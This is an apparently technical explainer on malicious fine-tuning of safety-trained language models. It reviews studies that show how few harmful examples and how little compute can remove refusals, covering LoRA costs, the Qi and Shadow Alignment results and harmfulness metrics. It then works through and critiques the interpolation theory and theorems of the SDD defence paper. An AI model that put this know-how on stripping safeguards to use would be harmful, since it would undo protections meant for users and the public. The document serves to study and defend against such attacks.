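# Malicious fine-tuning as movement of a model's weights toward a near-optimal harmful solution

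## What malicious fine-tuning is and what the attacker needs

Malicious fine-tuning is the further training of a safety-trained language model to make it comply with harmful requests. A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one), and a very long list of numbers, called the model's weights or parameters, determines those predictions. Before release, developers train their models to refuse requests for help with things like fraud or malware. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers, but others publish them, which lets anyone download the model, run it privately and continue training it. That training can remove the refusals, and since late 2023 researchers have repeatedly shown how little effort this takes.

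It is less clear why the attack needs so little, or how long any safety training could withstand an attacker who is free to keep training the model. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) offered a theoretical account, along with a defence, in *SDD* (Self-Degraded Defense). They treat the attacked model as a mixture of the original model and a hypothetical one that is nearly optimal for the harmful task. Judging that account requires some knowledge of what training does to weights and what the attacker wants.

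### Weights, loss and gradient steps

GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 175 billion weights. Developers train such a model on text, or on pairs of a prompt and the response they want. The *loss* measures how badly the model predicts the wanted text. For each token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct token. The loss is about 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 at a probability of 0.01.

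The training software then computes the *gradient*, which is, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. A gradient step moves all the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the whole list of weights after $t$ steps, $L$ is the loss, and $\eta$, the *learning rate*, sets how far a step goes. Common optimisers follow the same idea but also adjust the step for each weight separately. Each step normally uses a small batch of examples, and one pass through all the examples is an *epoch*.

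Fine-tuning is this same procedure, started from weights that already work. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write it as the search for a change $\Delta\theta$ to the released weights $\theta$:

$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\,(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

Each of the $m$ examples consists of a system prompt $s_i$, a user's message $u_i$ and a target answer $a_i$. The formula is the same whether $a_i$ is harmless or harmful, so an attacker can use the same training method as the developer.

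Changing every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a cheaper way, low-rank adaptation. A model's weights sit mostly in large matrices. LoRA freezes such a matrix $W_0$ and learns only an addition to it, in the form of a product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is very small. A square matrix with 12,288 rows holds about 151 million weights; with $r = 2$, LoRA trains 49,152 numbers instead. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins at the original model. Afterwards, the user can add $BA$ to $W_0$ to get an ordinary model of the usual size. On GPT-3, LoRA cut the number of trainable parameters by up to 10,000 times and the memory for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, so an attacker can use cheaper hardware.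 It also matters for the theory that LoRA restricts the directions in which the weights can move, although the merged model is still a complete list of weights that anyone can compare with the original, number by number.

### What safety training does to a model's answers

Developers usually teach refusal with example dialogues and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the responses human raters prefer. A typical refusal opens with an apology or "I cannot" and ends there.

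According to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), safety training mostly changes the model's probabilities over the first few tokens of its answer, just enough to start a refusal, and safety quickly fails if the answer starts differently. More than two years later, *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models this way. This partly explains why a small change in the weights can have a large effect on behaviour.

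Safety training no longer aims only for flat refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a reward that penalises unsafe output in proportion to its severity and gives credit for whatever help stays within the limits. A model trained this way may give a partial answer where an older one would have refused. A test that only checks for refusal phrases will count a safe partial answer as compliance.

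### The line between two models

If a model had only two weights, each possible setting of them would be a point on a sheet of graph paper. *Weight space* is the same thing with billions of axes, and each point in it specifies every weight in the model.

Put the original model at (2, 1) and a thoroughly harmful one at (6, 9). The points on the straight line through them are

$$\lambda\,(2, 1) + (1 - \lambda)\,(6, 9)$$

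where the mixing coefficient $\lambda$ is the share of the original model that remains. At $\lambda = 1$ the model is untouched. At 0.75 it sits at (3, 3), at 0.5 at (4, 5), and at 0 it has reached the harmful model. Picking a point between the two is *interpolation*. Going past one of them is *extrapolation*: $\lambda = -0.25$ gives (7, 11), beyond the harmful end. With real models the arithmetic is identical, one weight at a time. Chen and colleagues place the attacked model on such a line, with $\lambda$ somewhere between 0 and 1.

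A straight line connects any two models of the same shape, whatever route training took between them. Gradient steps follow the local slope, so a run could go from (2, 1) to (5, 1) and then to (6, 9), touching the line only at its two ends. If a model's weights are halfway between those of two other models, its behaviour isn't necessarily halfway between theirs. We would have to test the model at (4, 5) to learn whether it is half as harmful as the one at (6, 9), just as harmful, or only produces gibberish.

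### Who moves when

With open weights, the defender acts once, before release, and the attacker controls everything afterwards. Chen and colleagues assume the attacker can retrain the model on any data with any loss function, so rules about how people may train it are useless and any protection must already be in the weights. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) add in *A Few Steps Further* that the defender can also train for longer but has to commit first, while the attacker inspects the released weights before choosing a training budget.

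*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) defines a successful defence in terms of that budget. The attacker lowers the model's loss on harmful examples step by step until the money for computing runs out. A model has *strong resistance* if its harmfulness never crosses a chosen threshold, however long the training, and *weak resistance* if crossing the threshold takes more steps than the attacker can afford. A claim of weak resistance therefore means little unless it specifies the attacker's budget, and budgets vary enormously. Qi and colleagues spent less than $0.20 on one of their attacks. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a study OpenAI carried out before releasing its gpt-oss models, assumed a skilled adversary with millions of dollars of computing time but without the means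 to build a comparable model from scratch.

OpenAI's study also uses "malicious fine-tuning" broadly, to cover both anti-refusal training, which only removes the model's reluctance, and training meant to make the model more capable in a dangerous field where it does poorly. Rosati and colleagues draw a similar distinction. Most of the theory and most of the attack experiments concern anti-refusal training, where the attacker brings out what the model can already do. When OpenAI did this kind of training, refusals of unsafe prompts fell to nearly 0%, while scores on benchmarks such as GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, held up. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) therefore says that risk testing for an open release should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model, including fine-tuning.

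A hosted fine-tuning service gives the customer less control than holding the weights does. The customer uploads data, and the provider runs the training and keeps the weights. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) surveys the setting in which the customer controls only the data, and the provider can filter that data or change the training method. Qi and colleagues tried one such change on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model available only through the company's servers. Mixing 100 safety examples into 100 harmful ones cut the share of test prompts that drew a maximally harmful answer from 91.8% to 23.0%. Someone who holds the weights would leave the safety examples out. Providers can also fail to use their control. For example, OpenAI's checks on uploaded data at the time flagged none of the 100 harmful examples. As Rosati and colleagues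 point out, a defence that works on open weights should also work on a hosted service, but the reverse does not hold.

Fine-tuning on harmless data also often damages a model's safeguards by accident. Chen and colleagues call this benign fine-tuning, and reserve "malicious" for training that deliberately steers a model towards harm. In tests by Qi and colleagues, one epoch of training on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers, raised the rate of maximally harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open model from Meta. They suggest that the model may be forgetting its safety training, or that training for helpfulness conflicts with it. Deliberate attacks achieve much larger increases, but these results suggest that refusal is not firmly fixed in the weights to begin with.

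### Harmful and still capable

Zloczower and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model complies with harmful requests and keeps its general capability. They include the second requirement because a compliant model is no use to an attacker if it can't carry out the requests. A defence can target either requirement. The two need separate measurements, and the choice of measure matters a good deal.

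To measure harmfulness, Qi and colleagues wrote 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories of prohibited use and had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 5. The *harmfulness score* is the average rating, and the *harmfulness rate* is the fraction of answers rated 5. Other researchers counted the answers that were not refusals, which is a poor guide to harmfulness. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) collected human ratings of 1,361 responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety training. On a scale from 0 to 1, searching for refusal phrases overstated harmfulness by 0.48 on average, because many answers that were not refusals were vague or incoherent.

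Their replacement, the StrongREJECT score, gives no credit for a refusal and otherwise grades the content:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

A language model judges each answer, marking "refused" as 0 or 1 and grading specificity and convincingness from 1 to 5. The formula uses these two grades rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An answer that complies, with 4 for specificity and 5 for convincingness, scores (0.75 + 1)/2, or about 0.88. The judge's scores came within 0.02 of the human ratings on average. A harmfulness rate of 80% and a StrongREJECT score of 0.8 are different quantities, so comparing them across studies is risky.

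Capability is usually tested with multiple-choice questions. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced the best-known test, MMLU, which has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects. Zloczower and colleagues average accuracy on MMLU and three other tests, using 600 questions in all, and acknowledge that this measure is only a proxy. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, use MMLU-Pro, a harder successor, and count an attack as successful only if accuracy drops by no more than a tenth of its starting value. For example, a model that starts at 59% must stay above about 53%.

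When Hossain and colleagues dropped that limit and tuned an attack on the open model Qwen3-8B only for the highest StrongREJECT score, the model's MMLU-Pro accuracy fell from 59% to 18%. So a judge can rate answers as specific and convincing even when the model that produced them has lost most of its knowledge. Multiple-choice accuracy is a crude stand-in for the ability to write long, correct instructions, but it does not seem to be arbitrary. In the same experiments, when MMLU-Pro accuracy fell by 10% or more, scores on tests of instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding fell by at least as much in 79–89% of cases.

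Theoretical work tends to use loss instead of scores. Harmful loss is the average prediction loss on harmful prompts paired with compliant answers, and capability loss is the same quantity on ordinary tasks. Low harmful loss shows that the model fits the attacker's examples, but scores are still needed to determine whether it also gives useful answers to new harmful requests.

### The first demonstrations

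Two papers from October 2023 made the problem widely known. In one, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples. With only 10, the harmfulness rate rose from 1.8% to 88.8% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 50.0% on Llama-2, where the attack took five gradient steps. With 100 examples, Llama-2 reached 80.0%. The test prompts did not overlap with the training examples, so the models had learned something more general than the answers they were trained on.

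In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) attacked eight open models from five organisations, using 100 examples and about an hour of computing on one graphics processor. By comparison, the developers of Llama-2-13B-Chat had used around 100,000 examples for its safety training. The researchers tested the models on 200 sensitive questions from categories absent from the attack's training data. Before the attack, the models' answers violated their safety rules on 0% to 25.5% of these questions, and afterwards on 98.0% to 99.5%.

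Yang and colleagues checked the second requirement most thoroughly, using six tests of knowledge and reasoning. Llama-2-13B-Chat averaged 55.8 before the attack and 55.1 after it, and its MMLU score fell from 54.6 to 54.5. Some of the other models scored slightly higher after the attack.

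## The interpolation model, step by step

Chen and colleagues assume the straight line, in a statement they label Assumption 1, rather than deriving it from the way training works. The rest of their theory depends on this assumption. It applies to a two-part classifier, which is far simpler than a language model. The *feature selector* $\Phi$ is a list of zeros and ones that marks which properties of the input the model uses. The *classifier* $w$ turns the selected properties into a score for each possible answer, and the model gives the answer with the highest score. Safety in this setup means picking the right answer from a fixed list.

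### Assumption 1

Write $(\Phi_o, w_o)$ for the original model, $(\Phi_a, w_a)$ for the attacked model and $(\Phi_h, w_h)$ for the near-optimal harmful model. According to Assumption 1, there is some $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 for which the model

$$\Phi_h = \frac{\Phi_a - \lambda\,\Phi_o}{1-\lambda}, \qquad w_h = \frac{w_a - \lambda\,w_o}{1-\lambda}$$

is near-optimal for the task. If $\xi(f)$ is the accuracy of a model $f$ on that task, and $f_{\text{opt}}$ is the best model there could be, near-optimal means

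$$|\xi(f_{\text{opt}}) - \xi(f_h)| \le \epsilon$$

for some $\epsilon$ very close to zero.

In this form the equation is an extrapolation: start at the original model, go through the attacked one, and keep going. Subtracting $w_o$ from both sides shows how far:

$$w_h - w_o = \frac{w_a - w_o}{1-\lambda}$$

The harmful model lies in the same direction from the starting weights as the attacked model, but $1/(1-\lambda)$ times as far away. It is four times as far at $\lambda = 0.75$ and ten times as far at $\lambda = 0.9$.

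Now multiply the first pair of equations by $1-\lambda$ and move the original model's term to the other side:

$$\Phi_a = \lambda\,\Phi_o + (1-\lambda)\,\Phi_h, \qquad w_a = \lambda\,w_o + (1-\lambda)\,w_h$$

This is the interpolation equation described earlier, written in a different form. Extrapolating from the earlier points (2, 1) and (3, 3) with $\lambda = 0.75$ gives $((3, 3) - 0.75\,(2, 1))/0.25 = (1.5, 2.25)/0.25 = (6, 9)$, which is the harmful model's position.

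Chen and colleagues justify the assumption in one sentence, saying that it fits the intuition behind optimisation. They presumably mean that an attack moves the weights in a useful direction but stops before reaching the near-optimal solution. That is plausible for an attack of five gradient steps. But "near-optimal" refers to accuracy on a single task. The attacker that Zloczower and colleagues describe also needs the model to keep its general capability, and Assumption 1 does not guarantee that the model at the harmful end of the line has any.

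### Camels, cows and dogs

The two-part classifier and most of the formulas that go with it come from Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They were trying to explain why averaging the weights of two image classifiers often gives a better classifier than either, especially on pictures unlike the training pictures. Their paper is not about attacks. In one case, they mixed the weights of CLIP, an image model, from before and after fine-tuning on the photo collection ImageNet. On five altered versions of ImageNet, which include sketches and objects in unusual poses, the original model averaged 58.1% accuracy, the fine-tuned model 53.8%, and the mixture 63.0%.

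The explanation starts with training pictures of three animals. Camels have brown fur and stand on sand, cows have dotted fur and stand on grass, and dogs have black fur and are on a floor. Shape is an invariant feature because it identifies the animal in any setting. Background and fur are spurious features, since they identify the animal only as long as the pattern from training continues.

Suppose one model uses shape and background, and another uses shape and fur. Both do well on the training pictures. On a new picture of a brown dog on grass, the first model gives scores of 0.4 for dog, 0.6 for cow and 0 for camel because of the grass. The second gives 0.4 for dog, 0 for cow and 0.6 for camel because of the brown fur. Both models are wrong, but their average scores are 0.4 for dog and 0.3 for each of the others, so the averaged prediction is correct. Both models give dog 0.4 because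 they share the reliable feature, shape, while their mistakes fall on different animals, so averaging halves each wrong score.

The theory that Chen and colleagues use to explain how mixing destroys safety was first developed to explain why mixing helps. It can explain both because the outcome depends on what the two models have learned, but its origin affects the shape of the curve worked out below.

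For a model that has to refuse harmful requests, an invariant feature might be whether the answer would help someone do harm. A spurious one might be the word "kill", which also appears when a programmer asks how to kill a stuck process. These examples are only illustrations; Chen and colleagues adopt the two categories but don't name any such features in a language model.

### Turning features into votes

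Lin and colleagues formalize the example with $K$ equally common classes and features that each have a typical value for each class. For example, the typical background is floor for dogs, grass for cows and sand for camels. In training, every feature takes the typical value for the true class. In a new setting, the invariant features still do. Each spurious feature keeps its training pattern with probability $1-p$. With probability $p$, the *shift probability*, it instead takes the typical value for a class drawn at random from all $K$. The draw can pick the true class, so a spurious feature is still correct with probability $1 - p + p/K$. With two classes and $p = 0.9$, that is 55%.

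The draw happens once per setting, not once per picture. In one setting every dog may be on grass, and in another every dog may be on a floor. A model therefore tends to get nearly all the dogs right in one setting and nearly all wrong in another. In the theory, accuracy is an average over the possible settings. Chen and colleagues use this kind of accuracy throughout, on the grounds that a language model constantly handles tasks beyond its training.

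The model then adds up the features that the selector marks. If the input has features $x_1, x_2, x_3$ and the selector is (1, 1, 0), the sum is $x_1 + x_2$. The classifier is the one that performs best on the training data for that choice of features.

Two more assumptions keep the arithmetic simple, and Chen and colleagues inherit both:

- *Small noise.* Every feature comes with a random disturbance of standard deviation $\sigma$, and the disturbances together have to be small enough that $F\!\left(\frac{1}{\sigma(n'_v+n'_s)}\right)^{K} \ge 1-\epsilon$. Here $F$ is the standard normal distribution function, and $n'_v$ and $n'_s$ are the largest numbers of invariant and spurious features a model can learn. With ten classes, 20 features and $\sigma = 0.01$, the left-hand side is $F(5)^{10}$, which falls short of 1 by about three millionths. Noise then decides the answer only when two classes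 are tied.
- *Orthogonality.* The typical values of the features are vectors of length 1, all at right angles to each other. Multiplying the vector for grass by the vector for floor, or by any fur colour, gives zero.

Together these reduce the classifier to a count of votes. Each feature a model uses gives one vote to the class whose value it shows, and nothing to any other class. This is very different from the inside of a language model, but it lets us check the results by hand.

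Take three classes, $p = 0.9$, and a model with two invariant and three spurious features, looking at dogs. Dog starts with two votes. Cow can beat it only if all three spurious features show the value for cow, which has probability $(p/3)^3 = 0.027$. Cow can tie with dog if two show cow and the other shows camel, which has probability $3\,(p/3)^3 = 0.081$, and half of the ties go the wrong way. Camel has the same chances. The total probability of error is $2 \times (0.027 + 0.0405) = 0.135$, so accuracy is 0.865. Lin and colleagues simulated this case and got 0.866. (The formula they print for it in their Proposition 1, $1 - p^3/9$, would give 0.919 and looks like a slip. The count gives $1 - 5p^3/27$.)

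Averaging this model with another of the same kind that uses five different features gives dog four votes to start with. Cow then needs votes from four of the six spurious features to tie. In the simulation, accuracy rises to 0.974.

### The accuracy formulas

With dozens of features, counting cases becomes tedious, and Lin and colleagues switch to a normal approximation. For a single model with $n_v$ invariant and $n_s$ spurious features, they get

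$$\text{accuracy} = F_p\!\left(\frac{(1-p)\,n_s + n_v}{\sqrt{n_s}}\right)$$

The case of two classes shows where this comes from. Let a vote for the right class count as +1 and a vote for the wrong one as −1. An invariant feature always contributes +1. A spurious feature contributes −1 with probability $p/2$ and +1 otherwise, so its average is $1-p$ and its variance is $1-(1-p)^2 = p(2-p)$. The total of all votes then has an average of $(1-p)n_s + n_v$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n_s\,p(2-p)}$, and the model is right when the total is above zero. If $x$ is the fraction in the formula above, the probability of that is

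$$F_p(x) = F\!\left(\frac{x}{\sqrt{p(2-p)}}\right)$$

With more than two classes, the right answer must score higher than every wrong answer. $F_p(x)$ is the probability that $K-1$ correlated normal variables, each with mean $x$, are all positive. Each variable has variance $p(K+2-pK)/K$, and each pair has covariance $p(K+1-pK)/K$. Setting $K = 2$ leaves one variable with variance $p(2-p)$, which agrees with the direct calculation. For any $K$, a larger $x$ means higher accuracy.

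For an equal mixture of two models' weights, let $n_v$ and $n_s$ be one model's feature counts and $m_v$ and $m_s$ the other's. The two have $n_{vo}$ invariant and $n_{so}$ spurious features in common. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = F_p\!\left(\frac{(1-p)(n_s + m_s + 2n_{so}) + n_v + m_v + 2n_{vo}}{\sqrt{n_s + m_s + 14\,n_{so}}}\right)$$

The 2 and 14 in the formula come from the shared features. Mixing two models' weights mixes both the selector and the classifier. A shared feature counts double in each, so it gets four votes where an unshared feature gets one. The $n_s + m_s$ in the formula already includes each shared feature twice, so the formula adds another $4 - 2 = 2$ to the average for each one. The variance grows with the square of the votes, so the formula adds another $16 - 2 = 14$ to it for each shared feature.

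According to the formula, mixing two equally good models with no features in common multiplies $x$ by $\sqrt{2}$, which is the benefit Lin and colleagues set out to explain. They also found that, with $p = 0.9$, a model with 5 invariant and 20 spurious features usually gains accuracy from an equal mixture but loses accuracy if its partner has no invariant features. A thoroughly harmful model is such a partner, at least when the task is to respond safely.

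### A worked example

Neither paper calculates how safety changes along the whole line, but the model is simple enough that we can. This example uses two classes and $p = 0.9$. For the task of responding safely, the original model has 5 invariant and 20 spurious features, and the harmful model has 0 invariant and 20 spurious features. The two models have no features in common.

The equal-mixture formula covers only $\lambda = 0.5$. For other values, we need the scores of the mixed model. With $X$ as the input, they are

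$$w_a^\top X\Phi_a = \lambda^2\,w_o^\top X\Phi_o + \lambda(1-\lambda)\left(w_o^\top X\Phi_h + w_h^\top X\Phi_o\right) + (1-\lambda)^2\,w_h^\top X\Phi_h$$

The middle term pairs one model's classifier with the other model's features. When the two models have no features in common, orthogonality makes this term zero. The original model's features therefore get $a = \lambda^2$ votes each, and the harmful model's get $b = (1-\lambda)^2$. Lin and colleagues found the same squaring when they studied an over-confident model, whose weights are too large by some factor. In their small three-class example, the accuracy of the mixture at $p = 0.9$ falls from about 97% to about 93.5% once that factor exceeds $\sqrt{5}$.

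Repeating the vote calculation with these weights gives

$$x = \frac{(1-p)(20a + 20b) + 5a}{\sqrt{20a^2 + 20b^2}}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = F\!\left(\frac{x}{\sqrt{p(2-p)}}\right)$$

| λ | Votes per original feature (a) | Votes per harmful feature (b) | x | Safety accuracy, formula | Safety accuracy, exact count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.565 | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| 0.75 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 1.605 | 94.7% | 94.4% |
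| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.423 | 92.4% | 92.3% |
| 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.5625 | 0.617 | 73.3% | 74.2% |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.447 | 67.3% | 67.1% |

The last column checks the normal approximation by adding up the binomial probabilities of every combination of right and wrong votes, splitting ties evenly. The two columns never differ by more than a percentage point. The formula also reduces, as it should, to the single-model formula at $\lambda = 1$ and to the equal-mixture formula at $\lambda = 0.5$.

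Halfway along the line, the model has lost about two percentage points of safety accuracy out of an eventual 27. If behaviour changed in proportion to the weights, it would have lost half, and accuracy would be about 81%. The loss is smaller mainly because each model's features count in proportion to the square of that model's share of the mixture. At $\lambda = 0.75$, a quarter of the mixture is harmful, but each of the original's features counts nine times as much as each of the harmful model's. At $\lambda = 0.25$ the ratio is reversed, and the original's five reliable features have little effect against the harmful model's 20 nearly random ones. Half of the total loss has happened by about $\lambda = 0.35$.

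Accuracy even rises slightly at first, to a peak of about 94.9% near $\lambda = 0.65$, and it drops below its starting value only at about $\lambda = 0.56$. This is the averaging effect from the animal pictures. The harmful model's spurious features are right slightly more often than wrong, and their errors are independent of the original's, so adding a small amount of them makes the vote more reliable. The rise is tiny, and even smaller with the exact count. I wouldn't expect to see it in a real model.

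The plateau is less robust than it looks in the table, because it depends on the two models having no features in common. Suppose instead that 10 of their 20 spurious features are the same. A shared feature keeps one full vote at every point on the line, since $\lambda^2 + 2\lambda(1-\lambda) + (1-\lambda)^2 = 1$, while the votes of the original's five invariant features shrink as $\lambda^2$. The same calculation then gives 94%, 89%, 80%, 70% and 67%, with no plateau. An attacked model starts out as a copy of the original, so the two ends of the line probably have a lot in common. The theory therefore allows a flat stretch followed by a sharp drop, but that is probably not the typical outcome.

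The percentages are not refusal rates either. The harmful model still scores 67% on safety, even though it has no reliable safety features. In this scheme, a spurious feature can become uninformative but never systematically misleading, so even at $p = 1$ a two-class model does no worse than random guessing. With $K$ classes instead of two, the minimum accuracy would fall to $1/K$, but the errors would still be random, whereas an attacker trains a model to give one particular kind of wrong answer. The real models that Yang and colleagues attacked broke their safety rules on at least 98% of test questions.

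### What the assumption leaves open

At $\lambda = 0$, the equation for the harmful model becomes $w_h = w_a$ and $\Phi_h = \Phi_a$, so the assumption requires only that the attacked model itself be near-optimal. Any attack that has converged on a near-optimal solution meets this requirement, whatever route it took, so the success of a long attack is not evidence for the straight line. The assumption has real content only for attacks that stop early. For those, it makes a prediction that one can test on real models, namely that pushing the weights further in the same direction would eventually produce a near-optimal harmful model.

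At the other end, where $\lambda = 1$, the original equations divide by zero. In the mixing form, the attacked model is identical to the original model, and the harmful model could be anything. Chen and colleagues allow $\lambda$ to take any value from 0 to 1 inclusive, but the assumption is meaningful only if 1 is excluded.

Between the ends, $\lambda$ can have more than one value. If the models at (6, 9) and (7, 11) are both near-optimal, then the attacked model at (3, 3) has $\lambda = 0.75$ measured against the first and $\lambda = 0.8$ measured against the second. We can use $\lambda$ to judge how far an attack has got only if we know which harmful model it is measured against.

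Assumption 1 describes one finished attacked model and does not involve time, so $\lambda$ should not be read as falling from 1 to 0 while the attacker trains. If a training run bends, the line from the original model through the current one can change during training. In the run described earlier, from (2, 1) to (5, 1) and then to (6, 9), the line at (5, 1) is horizontal and never reaches (6, 9). Without a rule connecting $\lambda$ to the number of gradient steps, a defender can't use the worked curve to determine how large a training budget the safety training would withstand.

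The selector is also a problem, because Chen and colleagues define it as a list of zeros and ones, and mixing two such lists gives fractions wherever they differ. A feature that the original model uses and the harmful model ignores gets the value $\lambda$ in the attacked model, say 0.75, which the definition does not allow. If all three selectors must contain only zeros and ones, then for any $\lambda$ strictly between 0 and 1 the equation holds only when they are identical, so the attack can't change which features the model uses. If the restriction applies only to the original and attacked models, the harmful model's selector can take values well outside the range from 0 to 1. At $\lambda = 0.75$, a feature that the attack has dropped gets a value of −3 in the harmful model, and one that it has added gets 4.

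The problem doesn't arise for Lin and colleagues, who average two trained models on purpose and never claim that training would produce the result. Chen and colleagues could fix it by letting the selector hold any number and reading 0.75 as "uses this feature at three-quarters strength", which is in effect what their proofs do. The second half of Assumption 1 would then follow from Lin and colleagues' model. In that model, the best classifier for a set of features is the sum of their typical values, so the best classifier for a mixed selector is the same mixture of the two classifiers. But the attacked model's features could no longer be counted, because a feature at three-quarters strength is neither learned nor unlearned.

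A larger gap lies between the two-part classifier and an actual network. To connect the two, Lin and colleagues take a network with two layers of weights, change each layer slightly, and split the effect on the output into a fixed term, a linear term that involves one layer's change at a time, and a term in which the two changes multiply each other. Only the product term has the form of their classifier. That is enough for their purpose, which is to explain why averaging two models' weights differs from averaging their outputs, because the product term accounts for the whole difference up to a small error.

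Chen and colleagues need the classifier to represent everything the attacked model does, which is a much stronger assumption. When the changes to the weights are small, the product term contributes less to the change than the linear part, which is proportional to $1-\lambda$. Replacing $\lambda^2$ and $(1-\lambda)^2$ in the worked example with $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$ leaves the accuracy at $\lambda = 0.5$ unchanged at 92%, but raises it at $\lambda = 0.25$ from 73% to 82%.

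## What the two theorems prove and where they fail

Chen and colleagues, who presented SDD at the 2025 annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, use the straight-line assumption to prove two theorems. Theorem 1 puts an upper limit on how well the attacked model can still respond safely, and they use it to explain why malicious fine-tuning works. Theorem 2 states that an attack can also lower a model's general ability, which is the effect their defence is designed to cause. Both proofs contain errors. Theorem 2 still holds because it claims very little, but Theorem 1 holds only for some values of $\lambda$.

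### What Theorem 1 states

Let $n_v$ and $n_s$ be the original model's invariant and spurious feature counts, $m_v$ and $m_s$ the harmful model's, and $n_{vo}$ and $n_{so}$ the numbers the two have in common. If $\xi_A$ is accuracy at responding safely, Theorem 1 states that

$$\xi_A(f_a) - \xi_A(f_o) \le F_p\!\left(\frac{(1-p)(n_s + m_s + 2n_{so}) + n_v + m_v + 2n_{vo}}{\sqrt{n_s + m_s + 14\,n_{so}}}\right) - F_p\!\left(\frac{(1-p)\,n_s + n_v}{\sqrt{n_s}}\right)$$

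The first term on the right is the equal-mixture formula from the previous section, and the second is the original model's accuracy. So the theorem amounts to the claim that an attacked model is never safer than an equal mixture of the original and the harmful model. The bound doesn't contain the mixing coefficient $\lambda$, so it should hold however far the attack has gone.

Chen and colleagues treat $m_s$, the harmful model's number of spurious features, as the main influence on the result and the other terms as constant or negligible. They argue that a well-aligned model has many invariant features for safety and few spurious ones, whereas a model that does well on malicious data must have many spurious ones. From this they infer that the change in accuracy is "likely to be negative" and conclude that aligned models are vulnerable to malicious fine-tuning.

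The algebra does not depend on the harmful model being near-optimal. It uses only the mixing equation, so it would hold for a mixture with any other model. Harmfulness enters the argument only through the informal claim that $m_s$ is large, which nobody has derived from the model's accuracy on the harmful task.

The checks below are not in either paper. They use the earlier worked example, which has two classes, $p = 0.9$, an original model with 5 invariant and 20 spurious features, and a harmful model with no invariant and 20 spurious features. The two models share no features unless stated otherwise.

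### Lemma 1 and the missing λ

The first term of the bound comes from Lemma 1, whose proof starts correctly. As in the worked example, each feature found only in the original model gets $\lambda^2$ votes, each found only in the harmful model gets $(1-\lambda)^2$, and each shared feature keeps one vote.

The next step, however, counts every unshared feature as one vote, whichever model it came from, and every shared feature as $C = 1/(\lambda(1-\lambda))$ votes. Those proportions would be right if each unshared feature had $\lambda(1-\lambda)$ votes. But $\lambda^2$, $(1-\lambda)^2$ and $\lambda(1-\lambda)$ are equal only at $\lambda = 1/2$, where $C = 4$. Lin and colleagues had worked out only this case.

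When the models share no features, the term containing $C$ is zero, so the lemma gives the same cap on accuracy for every $\lambda$. In the worked example the cap is 92.4%, but accuracy exceeds it for every $\lambda$ above 1/2. The attacked model has an accuracy of 94.7% at $\lambda = 0.75$, and the untouched model has 94.2%.

As $\lambda$ approaches 1, the attacked model turns back into the original and the change in accuracy goes to zero, so an upper bound that holds for every $\lambda$ can't be negative. Theorem 1 shows a loss of safety only when its right-hand side is negative, and in that case the theorem is false for some $\lambda$.

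The correct cap is easy to find when no features are shared. If $x_o$ and $x_h$ are the values of the single-model fraction for the original and the harmful model, the highest accuracy anywhere on the line is

$$F_p\!\left(\sqrt{x_o^2 + x_h^2}\right)$$

This value is never below the original model's accuracy, $F_p(x_o)$, and is 94.9% in the worked example. The half-and-half mixture reaches it only if both models have the same ratio of invariant to spurious features, which would be surprising for a safe model and a harmful one.

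The last part of the proof tries to extend the result from $\lambda = 1/2$ to other values. Chen and colleagues argue that accuracy falls as $C$ rises, and $C$ is smallest at $\lambda = 1/2$. (They write that this value "minimizes" the accuracy function, but their argument gives a maximum, which is also what an upper bound needs.) The argument relies on the claim that shared spurious features pointing to the right class never outnumber those pointing to any particular wrong class. This contradicts their description of the data, in which a spurious feature is more likely to point to the right class than to any other. With two classes, $p = 0.9$ and a single shared feature, the claim is false 55% of the time. The proof also leaves out the votes of shared invariant features, which grow with $C$ and push accuracy up.

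Shared features make the discrepancy larger. If the two models share 10 spurious features, the lemma caps accuracy at 80%, but the attacked model's accuracy at $\lambda = 0.75$ is 89%.

The cap holds in these examples when $\lambda < 1/2$. Theorem 1 can therefore describe an attack that has gone at least halfway to the harmful model, but it provides no way to tell whether a given attack has gone that far.

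### Adding spurious features

If an attack has gone exactly halfway, the formula is right. Even then, a large number of spurious features in the harmful model implies a large loss of safety only up to a point, unless $p = 1$.

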